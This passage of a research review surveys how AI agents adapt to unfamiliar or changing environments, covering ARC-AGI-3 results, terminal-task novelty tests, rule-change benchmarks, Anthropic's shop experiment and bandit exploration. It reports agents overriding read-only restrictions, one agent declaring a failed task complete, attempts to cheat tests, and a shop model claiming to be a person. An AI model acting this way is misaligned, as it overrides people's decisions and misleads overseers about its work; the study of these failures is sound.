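Raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the score by 24 percentage points with the Standard harness, but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. These runs cost about $17,000 to $19,000 each with the adapter and $26,000 to $48,000 with the Standard harness. A likely explanation is that, without a good memory, a model uses much of its reasoning to recover what it had already worked out. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. There would have been little private reasoning to preserve in that case,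 so the summarised history may have been the more important of the two settings.

Memory may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness also tests them under conditions that differ from their training.

Memory is not sufficient by itself either. With much the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, while Astra, the newer model, scored at least 98.4 per cent on the harder hidden ones at the effort levels in the table. The extra memory helped both models, but Astra also far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol without it, when both used the Standard harness. These scores don't establish that scale alone produced Astra's advantage, which could also have come from its data or its reinforcement learning.

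The result supports the view that a system needs to keep what it learns, but the added memory was modest. It was a general-purpose feature, the model's weights did not change, and the model had to remember each game only until it ended. Remembering was also easy in these tests, because a correct note about a rule stays correct throughout a game.

### Rules in the model's own shorthand

ARC Prize examined how Astra played and found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. Astra wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking each game's state and planning moves. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

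The four rules of BP35 show why this would help. They take a few dozen words to state, while a single frame takes about 4,000 characters. A model that has the rules can predict the result of a move without trying it, which saves actions, and it can keep the rules after the frames that revealed them are gone. A written rule is also easy to test. If Astra had noted that green supports disappear when clicked, a support that stayed in place would contradict the note.

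This is some evidence against the claim that neural networks only extend past data. Samothrakis and colleagues doubted that networks learn reusable abstractions, but Astra wrote down abstractions for a game it had presumably never seen. These were probably combinations of familiar ideas such as walls, gravity and keys, and the designers deliberately built the games from only such ideas. Astra's success therefore supports the reply that a model can form new hypotheses by combining familiar ideas, but it doesn't show that a model can create a new concept.

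### Better reasoning or more practice

Astra may have improved at reasoning in general, or OpenAI may have trained it on similar games. The format has been public since a preview in July 2025, so a developer could generate thousands of such games and reward a model for winning them.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent tasks similar to those in a test, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. With millions of such tasks, a new test task would closely resemble ones the model had already trained on. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. During a check of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The earlier tests use those colours, but nobody had told the model so or mentioned the tests by name.

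The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to make this harder by building the hidden games around mechanics that overlap little with the public ones. They also compared games in pairs, and counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, two games that each needed a 400-line program would be too similar if a single 400-line program could solve both.

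These precautions make it unlikely that a developer could teach a model the hidden rules directly, but a developer could still teach it habits that suit such games, like trying each key once, watching what changes and expecting later levels to build on the first. People who have played many video games have these habits too. Skill gained this way would count for less under Chollet's definition, and Lehman and colleagues' objection to practice at adapting would also apply.

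An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much a good strategy can matter. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent with a harness from Duke University. On BP35, the model scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

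The foundation concludes that success with a specially built harness does not carry over to unseen games. Its example does not clearly support this, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked on, and the harness appears to have helped greatly with one and not at all with the other. The experiment shows that Opus 4.6 could already read the grids and choose effective moves in March, when it was scoring almost nothing. Some of the later gains may therefore have come from models learning strategies that people previously had to supply.

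Games outside the ARC-AGI-3 format provide some evidence of a more general improvement. OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But this is a single example chosen by OpenAI, and players have written at length about the first *Slay the Spire*. A stronger test would give models that do well on ARC-AGI-3 unfamiliar games in a quite different format. If they did no better than their predecessors, practice would be the more likely explanation for their ARC-AGI-3 results.

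Both causes probably contributed. For many practical purposes the difference is unimportant, since a system with good exploration habits is useful however it learned them. But in an open environment it matters how far those habits generalize, and a score on one family of games cannot measure that.

### Winning without understanding

Keong Han Liew, an independent researcher, reports in *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) that strategies requiring no intelligence can reach a win in all 25 public games. Ten games needed a single action, and eight needed one action repeated between 50 and 200 times. The remaining seven took some probing, repetition or varied moves.

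Many of these wins are not real solutions. Liew found that a click without coordinates caused an error that the software reported as a win, and this error accounted for wins in 18 of the games. In another of Liew's experiments, an agent that chose actions at random for 200 steps won none of the 25 games. A game with at least six levels cannot legitimately end after one action. In the game FT09, which a small language model appeared to solve immediately in several runs, the software logged an error just before reporting the win.

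Even if every strategy worked, the finding would not apply to the official scores. Liew found the winning actions by searching each public game separately, and knowing which key wins one game does not help in choosing a key in a hidden one. The designers also checked that random play almost never wins a level beyond the first. The foundation had already ruled out the public games as a measure of progress and released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves. Liew agrees that only the hidden games are a genuine test.

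A second result in the same work is harder to dismiss. Liew entered a competition with a program that searches through sequences of actions, and reports a score of 30 per cent on its public leaderboard, which uses hidden games. Claude Opus 5 scored about the same in the official test, although the two tests are different. By Liew's account, the program tries out sequences offline before committing to a plan, whereas every attempt by people and models counted. Still, a middling score can evidently come from search with very little understanding. Scores near 100 per cent are harder to explain that way when every exploratory action counts.

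### How people and models explore

A score doesn't show how a player reached it, so Liu and colleagues asked people to think aloud as they played the 25 public games. They kept 144 successful attempts by 64 players and compared them with 119 successful attempts by language models for which written reasoning was available.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Rules recognised before they first took effect | 4.0% | 7.3% to 11.3% |
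| Attempts that drew an analogy with something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Attempts that included a rough, qualitative account of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Information-seeking actions that tested a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Information-seeking actions with no hypothesis in mind | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Average actions between a rule taking effect and the player recognising it | 90.8 | 24.4 |
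| Wrong conclusions later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |

People and models both used what they already knew. One model recognised a similarity to peg solitaire and another to the puzzle *Lights Out*. Both groups also spent about half of their information-seeking on testing a particular idea. For example, one person guessed that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport the character, then drew it to find out. Each group eventually corrected about three quarters of its recorded mistakes about the rules.

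People were more willing than the models to act without a hypothesis. One player who saw some purple objects for the first time said she did not know what they were, clicked them, and tried making another piece jump over them. This kind of exploration can reveal possibilities the player would not have thought to test. But the difference may be smaller than the table suggests, because another 35.5 per cent of the models' information-seeking combined several kinds of exploration, and almost none of the people's did.

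People also settled for less precise rules than models did. In a game called TU93, one player described an enemy as following her path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind it would be. A model recorded the five rows that a patrolling enemy visited and calculated that its round trip took eight moves. An exact account is better for planning in a small grid, but in a larger world an agent may only be able to form a rough one. Liu and colleagues suggest building tests too complex for models to describe cell by cell.

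Some of these contrasts may come from how the researchers obtained the data. The models played with harnesses designed to store observations, write rules as programs or test hypotheses, so their precision may reflect engineers' instructions. The human players knew that detailed commentary mattered more than speed, which could have made them less careful with actions. Models also write down many conclusions that a person would leave unspoken, which helps to explain why they have so many more recorded mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, but people checked 100 of its judgments about when a player had recognised a rule and agreed with 97.

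The comparison is evidence against the idea that models win these games without forming and revising beliefs about them. It doesn't show that human exploration is better, since the models recognised rules after fewer actions and then needed fewer moves to finish a level, 49.2 on average against 95.1 for people. Because it covers only successful attempts, it also cannot explain why a player fails.

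### What the games leave out

An ARC-AGI-3 game is unfamiliar, but it is much less open than a city street. Its designers wrote every rule, confirmed that people could win, and limited the player to seven kinds of action. The prompt describes the task as a game with something to win. Outside a game, an agent may have to discover that a problem exists, and some problems have no solution.

Mistakes also do little harm in these games. A player who tries an unknown object may lose a life or waste some moves but can restart the level, unlike a forager who tries an unfamiliar mushroom. An agent that learned to investigate everything by touching it would do well in the games but could be dangerous elsewhere. A score based on actions would not distinguish it from an agent that knew when to hold back.

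The games also involve little chance. The designers check each one by replaying recorded moves to confirm that they lead to the same result. One observation is therefore often enough to establish a rule. If a switch opened a door on only 70 per cent of presses, it would fail twice in a row 9 per cent of the time, and a player who ruled it out after two failures would sometimes be wrong. Most of the uncertainty in ARC-AGI-3 is epistemic, and careful exploration can remove nearly all of it.

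Finally, the rules a player learns stay true for the rest of the game. Later levels add new mechanics, but the start of a level is a cue to expect them. A player who has discovered that clicking a green support removes it, for example, can rely on that in every later level.

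## Noticing that the environment has changed

In an open environment, unlike in an ARC-AGI-3 game, a rule the agent has learned can stop applying without notice, and the agent has to discover this itself.

### Detect, diagnose, revise

Researchers call this problem *open-world novelty*. Pat Langley wrote about it for highly autonomous agents in 2020, and Mayank Kejriwal and three colleagues discussed its challenges and evaluation in 2024. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded work on it through its SAIL-ON programme. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how this literature divides adaptation into three steps: detecting the change, diagnosing its cause, and revising knowledge or behaviour.

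In the coin example, detection means seeing that 2 heads in 20 tosses is far too few for the old coin. Diagnosis means concluding that somebody swapped the coin rather than, for example, that the caller is lying. Revision means predicting from the new tosses alone. A learner can complete one step and fail at the next.

Whether a change matters depends on the agent's plan. A new lock on the front door stops someone who comes in that way but doesn't affect someone who uses the back door. Much of the earlier research used robots, simulations or games, often with a separate component for each of the three steps. A language model usually has no such components, so it must rely on its training and harness for all three.

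### Breaking an assumption behind a working solution

Singh and colleagues tested language models that do tasks by running commands in a terminal. These agents make many assumptions that aren't in their instructions. For example, an agent may save its work in a directory called /workspace, assuming it can write there. If someone has made the directory read-only, the same commands fail, but the agent can still finish the task, for instance by restoring write access first.

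Their system, AGNI, produces changes like this automatically. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 throughout:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 studies the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them. These concern what the agent expects to find, which tools it can use, what the computer permits, and how the computer responds.
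3. GPT-5.5 proposes changes that would make one assumption false, then builds the altered environment and writes a solution that works in it.
4. AGNI checks that the original reference solution now fails and the new one succeeds. GPT-5.5 also attempts the altered task eight times and must succeed at least once.
5. GPT-5.5 reads those attempts. AGNI rejects the task if any success came without adapting to the change, or if any attempt tried to cheat the test.

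The instructions and the test for success stay the same, and nobody tells the agent what has changed. If $P_{\text{base}}$ is a model's success rate on the original tasks, $P_{\text{novel}}$ its rate on the altered ones, and $P_{\text{disc}}$ its rate when the instructions disclose the change, the two main measures are

$$\text{adaptation gap} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \text{recovery fraction} = \frac{P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}}$$

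A model that falls from 80 to 50 per cent has a gap of 30 points. If disclosure brings it back to 71 per cent, it has recovered 70 per cent of the gap.

The seven models scored as follows on 140 pairs of tasks from the Endless Terminals collection. The last column is the score on the altered tasks divided by the score on the original tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap in points | Share of success kept |
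|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 37% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 49% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 37% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | 63% |

A model's score on the original tasks does not reliably predict its other scores in the table. GPT-5.4-mini scored 5 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but 12 points lower on the altered ones. The average gaps on two other collections were 26.0 and 16.5 points.

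### How the choice of tasks shapes the gap

AGNI keeps only changes that break the reference solution, so some drop in success is almost guaranteed. On a real computer, many updates would not affect an agent's plan. The 30.7-point drop therefore doesn't estimate how often an agent would fail after an ordinary update.

The size of the gap also depends on the mix of changes. Singh and colleagues deliberately sampled changes of low, medium and high difficulty. If half the changes lowered a model's score by 10 points and half lowered it by 50, its gap would be 30 points. With nine mild changes for every severe one, the same model's gap would be 14. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are therefore more informative than the size of any one gap.

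Even those comparisons may be biased both for and against GPT-5.5. It was the only model that had to be able to solve both versions of every task, but the changes also targeted assumptions it had made. The second bias seems small, because the other models also used the changed part of the computer in over 90 per cent of attempts.

Singh and colleagues give no human score for comparison. An experienced programmer would presumably also lose some time or fail some tasks because of these changes, so we can't say whether the fall from 97.0 to 74.5 per cent is worse than a person's would be.

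It is also unclear whether restoring write access to a directory should always count as success, because someone may have made it read-only on purpose. In that case, the agent completes the task by overriding that person's decision. Cheating fails the tests, but they don't measure whether an agent can tell an accidental obstacle from a deliberate restriction. Singh and colleagues suggest testing respect for access limits in future work.

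### Seeing a change without explaining it

Telling the agents exactly what had changed recovered 71.7 per cent of the gap on average, with a range from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent across models. These figures may overstate how much of the gap comes from failing to notice changes, because an agent that knows about a change in advance can also plan around it from the start. It never has to explain a surprise or abandon a plan that was working.

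The agents' logs suggest that the two models differed mainly in what they did after noticing a problem. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was wrong in 80.6 per cent of its attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80.0 per cent. GPT-5.5 then found the cause in 78.5 per cent of attempts and got past the obstacle in 77.5 per cent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 per cent for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 repeated an approach that had already failed in 40.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 9.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 labelled the attempts, including its own, so small differences would mean little, but the differences after recognition are large.

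One task was to count how many lines in some log files contained each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The altered version stored the text in an encoding that puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. A GPT-5.4-mini agent treated its zero counts as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. A GPT-5.5 agent also treated its zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated the search, got the same result and reported it.

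In another task, an agent running GPT-OSS-120B had to create three files from a table but made four. The altered table repeated its header row, and the agent's script had treated the second header as data. The agent noticed the extra file but guessed, without looking at the table, that a blank line had caused it. It then tried to delete a file but used the wrong name, saw that there were still four files, and declared the task complete.

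More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on altered tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent. But Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

### Practice on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues also trained two models from the same family, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. This is one of the few comparisons that vary both model size and training variety while keeping the method the same. They trained each model with reinforcement learning, either on 8,000 ordinary tasks or on 4,000 ordinary tasks plus an altered version of each.

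| Model and training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, before this training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| 8 billion, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 8 billion, half altered tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| 14 billion, ordinary tasks | 65.3% | 24.6% | 38% |
| 14 billion, half altered tasks | 67.1% | 35.5% | 53% |

Ordinary training made the 8-billion-parameter model better at the tasks, but the share of its success it kept when the tasks were altered did not change. The gap between its results on the original and altered tasks therefore grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points, even though it did not become more brittle.

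The larger model handled unannounced changes better after the same kind of training, even though it trained for at most 300 steps and the smaller one for up to 500. This is direct evidence that size can help. But replacing half of the smaller model's training tasks with altered ones, while keeping the total number the same, helped slightly more than moving to the larger model. That variety came from a system that researchers built to produce it.

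Another training method had the 8-billion-parameter model predict the terminal's output as well as solve the ordinary tasks. Its success rate on altered tasks rose to 26.3 per cent, and it kept 38 per cent of its original success. This suggests that learning to predict an environment helps an agent act in it. Asking the model to label each action, for example as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, also helped. After training with these labels on the mixed tasks, it solved 37.9 per cent of the altered ones.

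The test tasks were new, but AGNI had created their alterations in the same way as those used in training. Lehman and colleagues' objection therefore applies, since practice on one kind of surprise may not prepare an agent for another. The benefits were much smaller on a harder set of tasks from a different source. Mixed training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on altered tasks from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.9 per cent with ordinary training and 5.5 per cent with mixed training.

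### When the rules change halfway through

A blocked directory produces an error message, but a rule can also change without anything visibly breaking, as when the chess rook suddenly moves like a bishop. The only sign is then that familiar decisions lead to worse results. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in this situation.

The agent decides a series of cases. For example, it might work for a bank and choose how strictly to treat each payment, from letting it through to blocking it. Each case has eight figures, only some of which matter, and a hidden rule determines which of four actions is best. The rule may add the relevant figures together, require all of several conditions, require any one of them, or check them in order of priority. The agent knows that the rule takes one of these four forms, but not which one.

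The agent faces 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, it may invent up to 16 cases of its own and see how well every action would do in them. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One relevant figure stops mattering and another takes its place, while the effect of a third reverses.

*Calibrated accuracy* gives partial credit for actions that are nearly as good as the best one, and is scaled so that random choice scores zero. It equals $(\bar p - \bar b)/(1 - \bar b)$, where $\bar p$ is the agent's average credit and $\bar b$ is what random choice would earn. An agent that earns 0.8 where random choice earns 0.5 scores 60 per cent.

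| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Different test cases tried | Correctly identified what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 13 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 5 | 6.3% |

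The score in the last column balances the changes an agent missed against those it reported wrongly. The table doesn't include any Claude model or GPT-6 Astra, which came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, so it doesn't show what the strongest systems can do.

It also does not isolate the effect of size. The smallest models did badly, but they also differed from the others in age, developer, reasoning settings and maximum answer length. Qwen3.8-27B has three times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B and scored three times as high, but it is also newer and has different reasoning settings. The developers of the leading models have not disclosed the models' sizes.

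In the batch after the unannounced change, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points among the six models that had learned something useful beforehand. By the last two batches, these models were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. In more than a third of the episodes that allowed the comparison, the agent described the rule exactly the same way before and after it changed. Agents were better at noticing that a new figure mattered than at noticing that a familiar one now had the opposite effect.

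The rule change explains only part of the low scores. When Wang and colleagues kept the rule fixed, calibrated accuracy rose by 6.2 points on average. The eight models averaged about 37 per cent in the standard test, so most of the shortfall remained. Letting agents keep a record of the cases they had already decided, with the results, raised accuracy by 9.4 points even though the rule still changed. When agents had to run more tests of their own, accuracy fell by 2.0 points on average.

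Wang and colleagues infer that the agents reason fairly well from good evidence but choose uninformative tests. They did not measure the quality of the tests directly. Repeating an earlier test is clearly useful, because a different result means the rule has changed. Most of the better models identified changes more accurately in episodes where they repeated more of their earlier tests, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated the most and finished third.

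Failure to imagine the right hypothesis explains little of the agents' difficulty here. The prompt described all four kinds of rule, and the rule never changed from one kind to another, so a statistician could have written down the whole hypothesis class in advance, as the second coin learner did with swaps. The models fell well short even in something close to a small world. Human players might have too, but the study didn't test this, because its volunteers judged whether the scenarios were plausible and did not play.

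### Changes that do not matter

An agent can make the opposite mistake and, because its surroundings look different, discard a rule that still holds. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 new text games whose hidden rules never change. Some rules contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not.

Each agent plays a game five or ten times. Its weights stay fixed, so any improvement from one attempt to the next has to come from what it keeps in its context or notes. In half of the games, the characters, menus or layout differ on each attempt. Scores are percentages of a reference score for each game:

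| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Average human | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best humans reached higher peak scores than any agent. But the researchers chose those people after the games, from the 21 to 30 students who played each one. The average student scored far below the leading models and improved about half as much. The models could also write and run programs, which the students could not.

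The improvement depended on memory. Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points between early and late attempts when it forgot each attempt before the next, and 16.9 when it kept a full record. With this model, the full record also worked better than several methods that condense experience into lessons, though the advantage was less consistent with other models. A condensed lesson can be wrong and hard to correct. In a game about combining gems, one agent tried a single combination of advanced gems and failed. Its notes then included a rule against trying any combination at that level, including one that would have worked.

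Scores depended on the harness even when the model stayed the same. Claude Opus 5 had a best score of 74.5 in a general-purpose harness and 81.8 in Anthropic's own, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 57.0 in the general-purpose harness to 74.3 in OpenAI's.

Changing the surroundings slowed some agents' improvement much more than others'. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when a game repeated exactly but by 2.2 when its details changed. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 4.1 and 3.5. In one game, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. Opus 5 identified which features the king accepted and looked for them on each new menu. GPT-5 Mini, in several attempts, kept serving whichever dish came first. It had remembered a choice that once worked without learning why, so it could not identify which changes to ignore.

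### A shop run by a language model

All of these tests end within hours and have a predefined score. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) was less structured and lasted about a month. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set prices, searched for suppliers and answered customers' messages. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves.

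The model adapted to some unexpected events. When an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense metal, others wanted one too, and the model began stocking "specialty metal items". But it quoted prices without checking its costs and sold the cubes at a loss. It also missed an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

Customers sometimes detected and diagnosed problems for the model. One pointed out that it was selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, but the model did not change its price. Another questioned a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so it depended on notes. Anthropic names learning and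 memory as substantial problems.

The strangest episode began when the model invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. After a real employee corrected the model, it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after noticing that the date was 1 April and inventing a meeting in which it was told the confusion was a joke. It therefore recovered by accepting a false explanation, and Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

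A second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from December 2025, describes a much healthier business. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the shop had expanded to New York and London. The company had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It had also added a customer database, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before ordering.

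The models and tools changed together, so the shop's results don't show the effect of each. The customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which made the job easier. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a procedure that required the model to check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Prices rose and promised waits grew longer, but both became more realistic.

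Adding a second agent as the shop's chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the new agent approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. A separate agent for custom merchandise did better, which the company attributes partly to a clear division of work.

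Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so these mistakes can't be used to predict what its current ones would do. They still illustrate the limits of procedures. Staff could require price checks because they had already seen the model quote careless prices. Nobody had written a procedure for reports of shoplifting, and when the model received one, it tried to hire an employee as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When an engineer proposed agreeing now on a price for onions to be bought in January, both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

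## Weighing evidence, exploring and forecasting

In *Project Vend*, the only way to learn whether a product would sell was to stock it, which took up space that a proven product could have filled. Researchers study this trade-off in a simpler form called the *multi-armed bandit*, named after a row of slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards and sees only the reward from the option it chose. It can explore an option it knows little about or exploit the one that looks best so far.

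*Regret* measures the cost of choosing badly. It is the total the agent could have expected from always choosing the best option, minus the total it could expect from the options it chose:

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $\mu^*$ is the average pay-off of the best option, and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average pay-off of the option chosen in round $t$. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) also describes harder versions, in which the pay-offs drift or an opponent sets them. The experiments that follow use fixed pay-offs, so they test how an agent copes with not knowing the pay-offs, but not how it copes with changes in them.

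### How a greedy chooser gets stuck

Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and option B does so with probability 0.5. A greedy chooser tries each once, then always takes the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A fails and B succeeds on those first tries. The chooser then never returns to A, because A's average is 0 and B's stays above 0 after its first success. In that case, the chooser collects about 100 fewer rewards over 1,000 rounds than it would by always choosing A, and the gap keeps growing with more rounds.

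An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm avoids this by adding a bonus for options it has seldom tried. In one common version, an option's score after $t$ rounds is

$$\text{average pay-off} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried that option and $C$ sets how much it explores. After the unlucky start above, with $C = 0.5$, A's score is all bonus and rises slowly as the rounds pass. If B pays about half the time, A's score overtakes B's after about ten rounds, and A gets another chance. Thompson sampling, another standard method, draws a plausible pay-off for each option from the agent's current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Both methods use second-order uncertainty, since two options with the same average get different treatment if the agent has tried one of them far more often.

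### Early tests of language models

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave bandit problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main version, one of five buttons gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like the greedy chooser. In more than 60 per cent of 500-round runs, it pressed the best button a few times and then never again.

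The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and the average reward from each. GPT-4 failed with the same prompt when the summary was replaced by the raw list of results. It therefore depended on the researchers' software to summarise the evidence, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues warned that summarising the history becomes a difficult problem in itself when there are many options and the agent has tried each only a few times.

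Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested models from the same period and found that they did better when told to find out which option was best than when told only to pull the best one. With the first instruction, GPT-4 performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling when two options' reward probabilities differed by at least 0.4, but not when they differed by 0.2. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tries needed to detect it, so the problem became harder for the standard algorithms too, but they still handled it better than GPT-4.

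The same fault persists in small models. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B for 500 rounds and measured a regret of 90.0, compared with 17.6 for UCB and 48.5 for the greedy algorithm. The greedy algorithm did better than the model partly because it tries every option at least once.

That regret was measured with the model always giving its most probable answer. Adding enough randomness to its choice of tokens cut the regret to 34.6. The researchers' own method cut it to 28.7 by having the model list several possible actions, then choosing among them almost at random early on and more selectively later. Neither change altered the model's weights, and most of the improvement came from randomness alone. Random choices soon cover every option in a bandit with only a few, but they would take much longer to reach anything useful in an environment with millions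 of possible actions.

### Names that mislead

An ordinary bandit algorithm receives only numbers, whereas a language model also reads the names of the options. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used this difference by varying the names. Agents had ten turns to choose among three options with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In one condition, the options had random strings for names. In others, the names suggested which option was best, and the suggestion was either right or the reverse of the truth.

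The table shows regret as a share of the worst possible, so an agent that always chose the worst option would score 1. An agent that tries each option once and then stays with the best scores 0.15. The ranges cover three settings, where the options were slot machines, farm fields or clothes to recommend.

| Agent | Random names | Names that rank the options correctly | Names that rank them in reverse |
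|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 to 0.47 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.79 to 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.15 | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, Qwen3 and Gemini explored as well as UCB, so the failures seen in 2024 no longer apply to all models, at least on a problem this easy. With accurate names, Qwen3 and OLMo beat UCB because they went straight to the best option. But the same behavior led to very poor results when the names were wrong. In the clothing setting, OLMo chose the option labelled "Highest Reward" on every turn of every run, so it never discovered that this option gave the lowest reward.

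Relying on names is usually sensible, and it is one of the things a model learns from broad data. A farmer choosing between "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" should start with the grassland. The error is to keep trusting the name without checking it, which is a small example of a closed-world assumption. Testing each alternative once would have been enough, because the pay-offs involved no chance.

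Other details that should not matter also changed how much the models explored. Subtracting 100 from every reward, so that the options gave −25, −50 and −75, left the differences between them unchanged, but OLMo's score in the same clothing test fell from 1.00 to 0.38. Austin and colleagues suggest that a model's response to a reward depends on the scale learned from its training text, where a negative number usually means something has gone wrong. With the original positive rewards, warning OLMo about misleading names and telling it to explore lowered the score even more, to 0.25, but in that case a person had supplied the suspicion.

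Gemini may have resisted misleading ranks partly because it could reason for longer. The researchers limited Qwen3 and OLMo to 150 tokens of thinking but set no limit for Gemini. Even Gemini was misled, with a score of 0.56, when the names were items of clothing and it had to judge them against the weather. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences between the models mean little.

### What training changes

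Training on bandits is an obvious remedy, and *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined what models learn from it. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in several ways. One model learned by imitating worked examples of the UCB calculation. The others learned by reinforcement, with a reward for the pay-off, for choosing options with low regret, or for making the same choice as UCB. The models trained on games of 50 rounds and were tested on games of 300.

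These are the results for the larger model on five-option problems of the kind it had trained on:

| Agent | Rounds in which it chose the best option | Runs in which it never chose the best option after round 150 |
|---|---|---|
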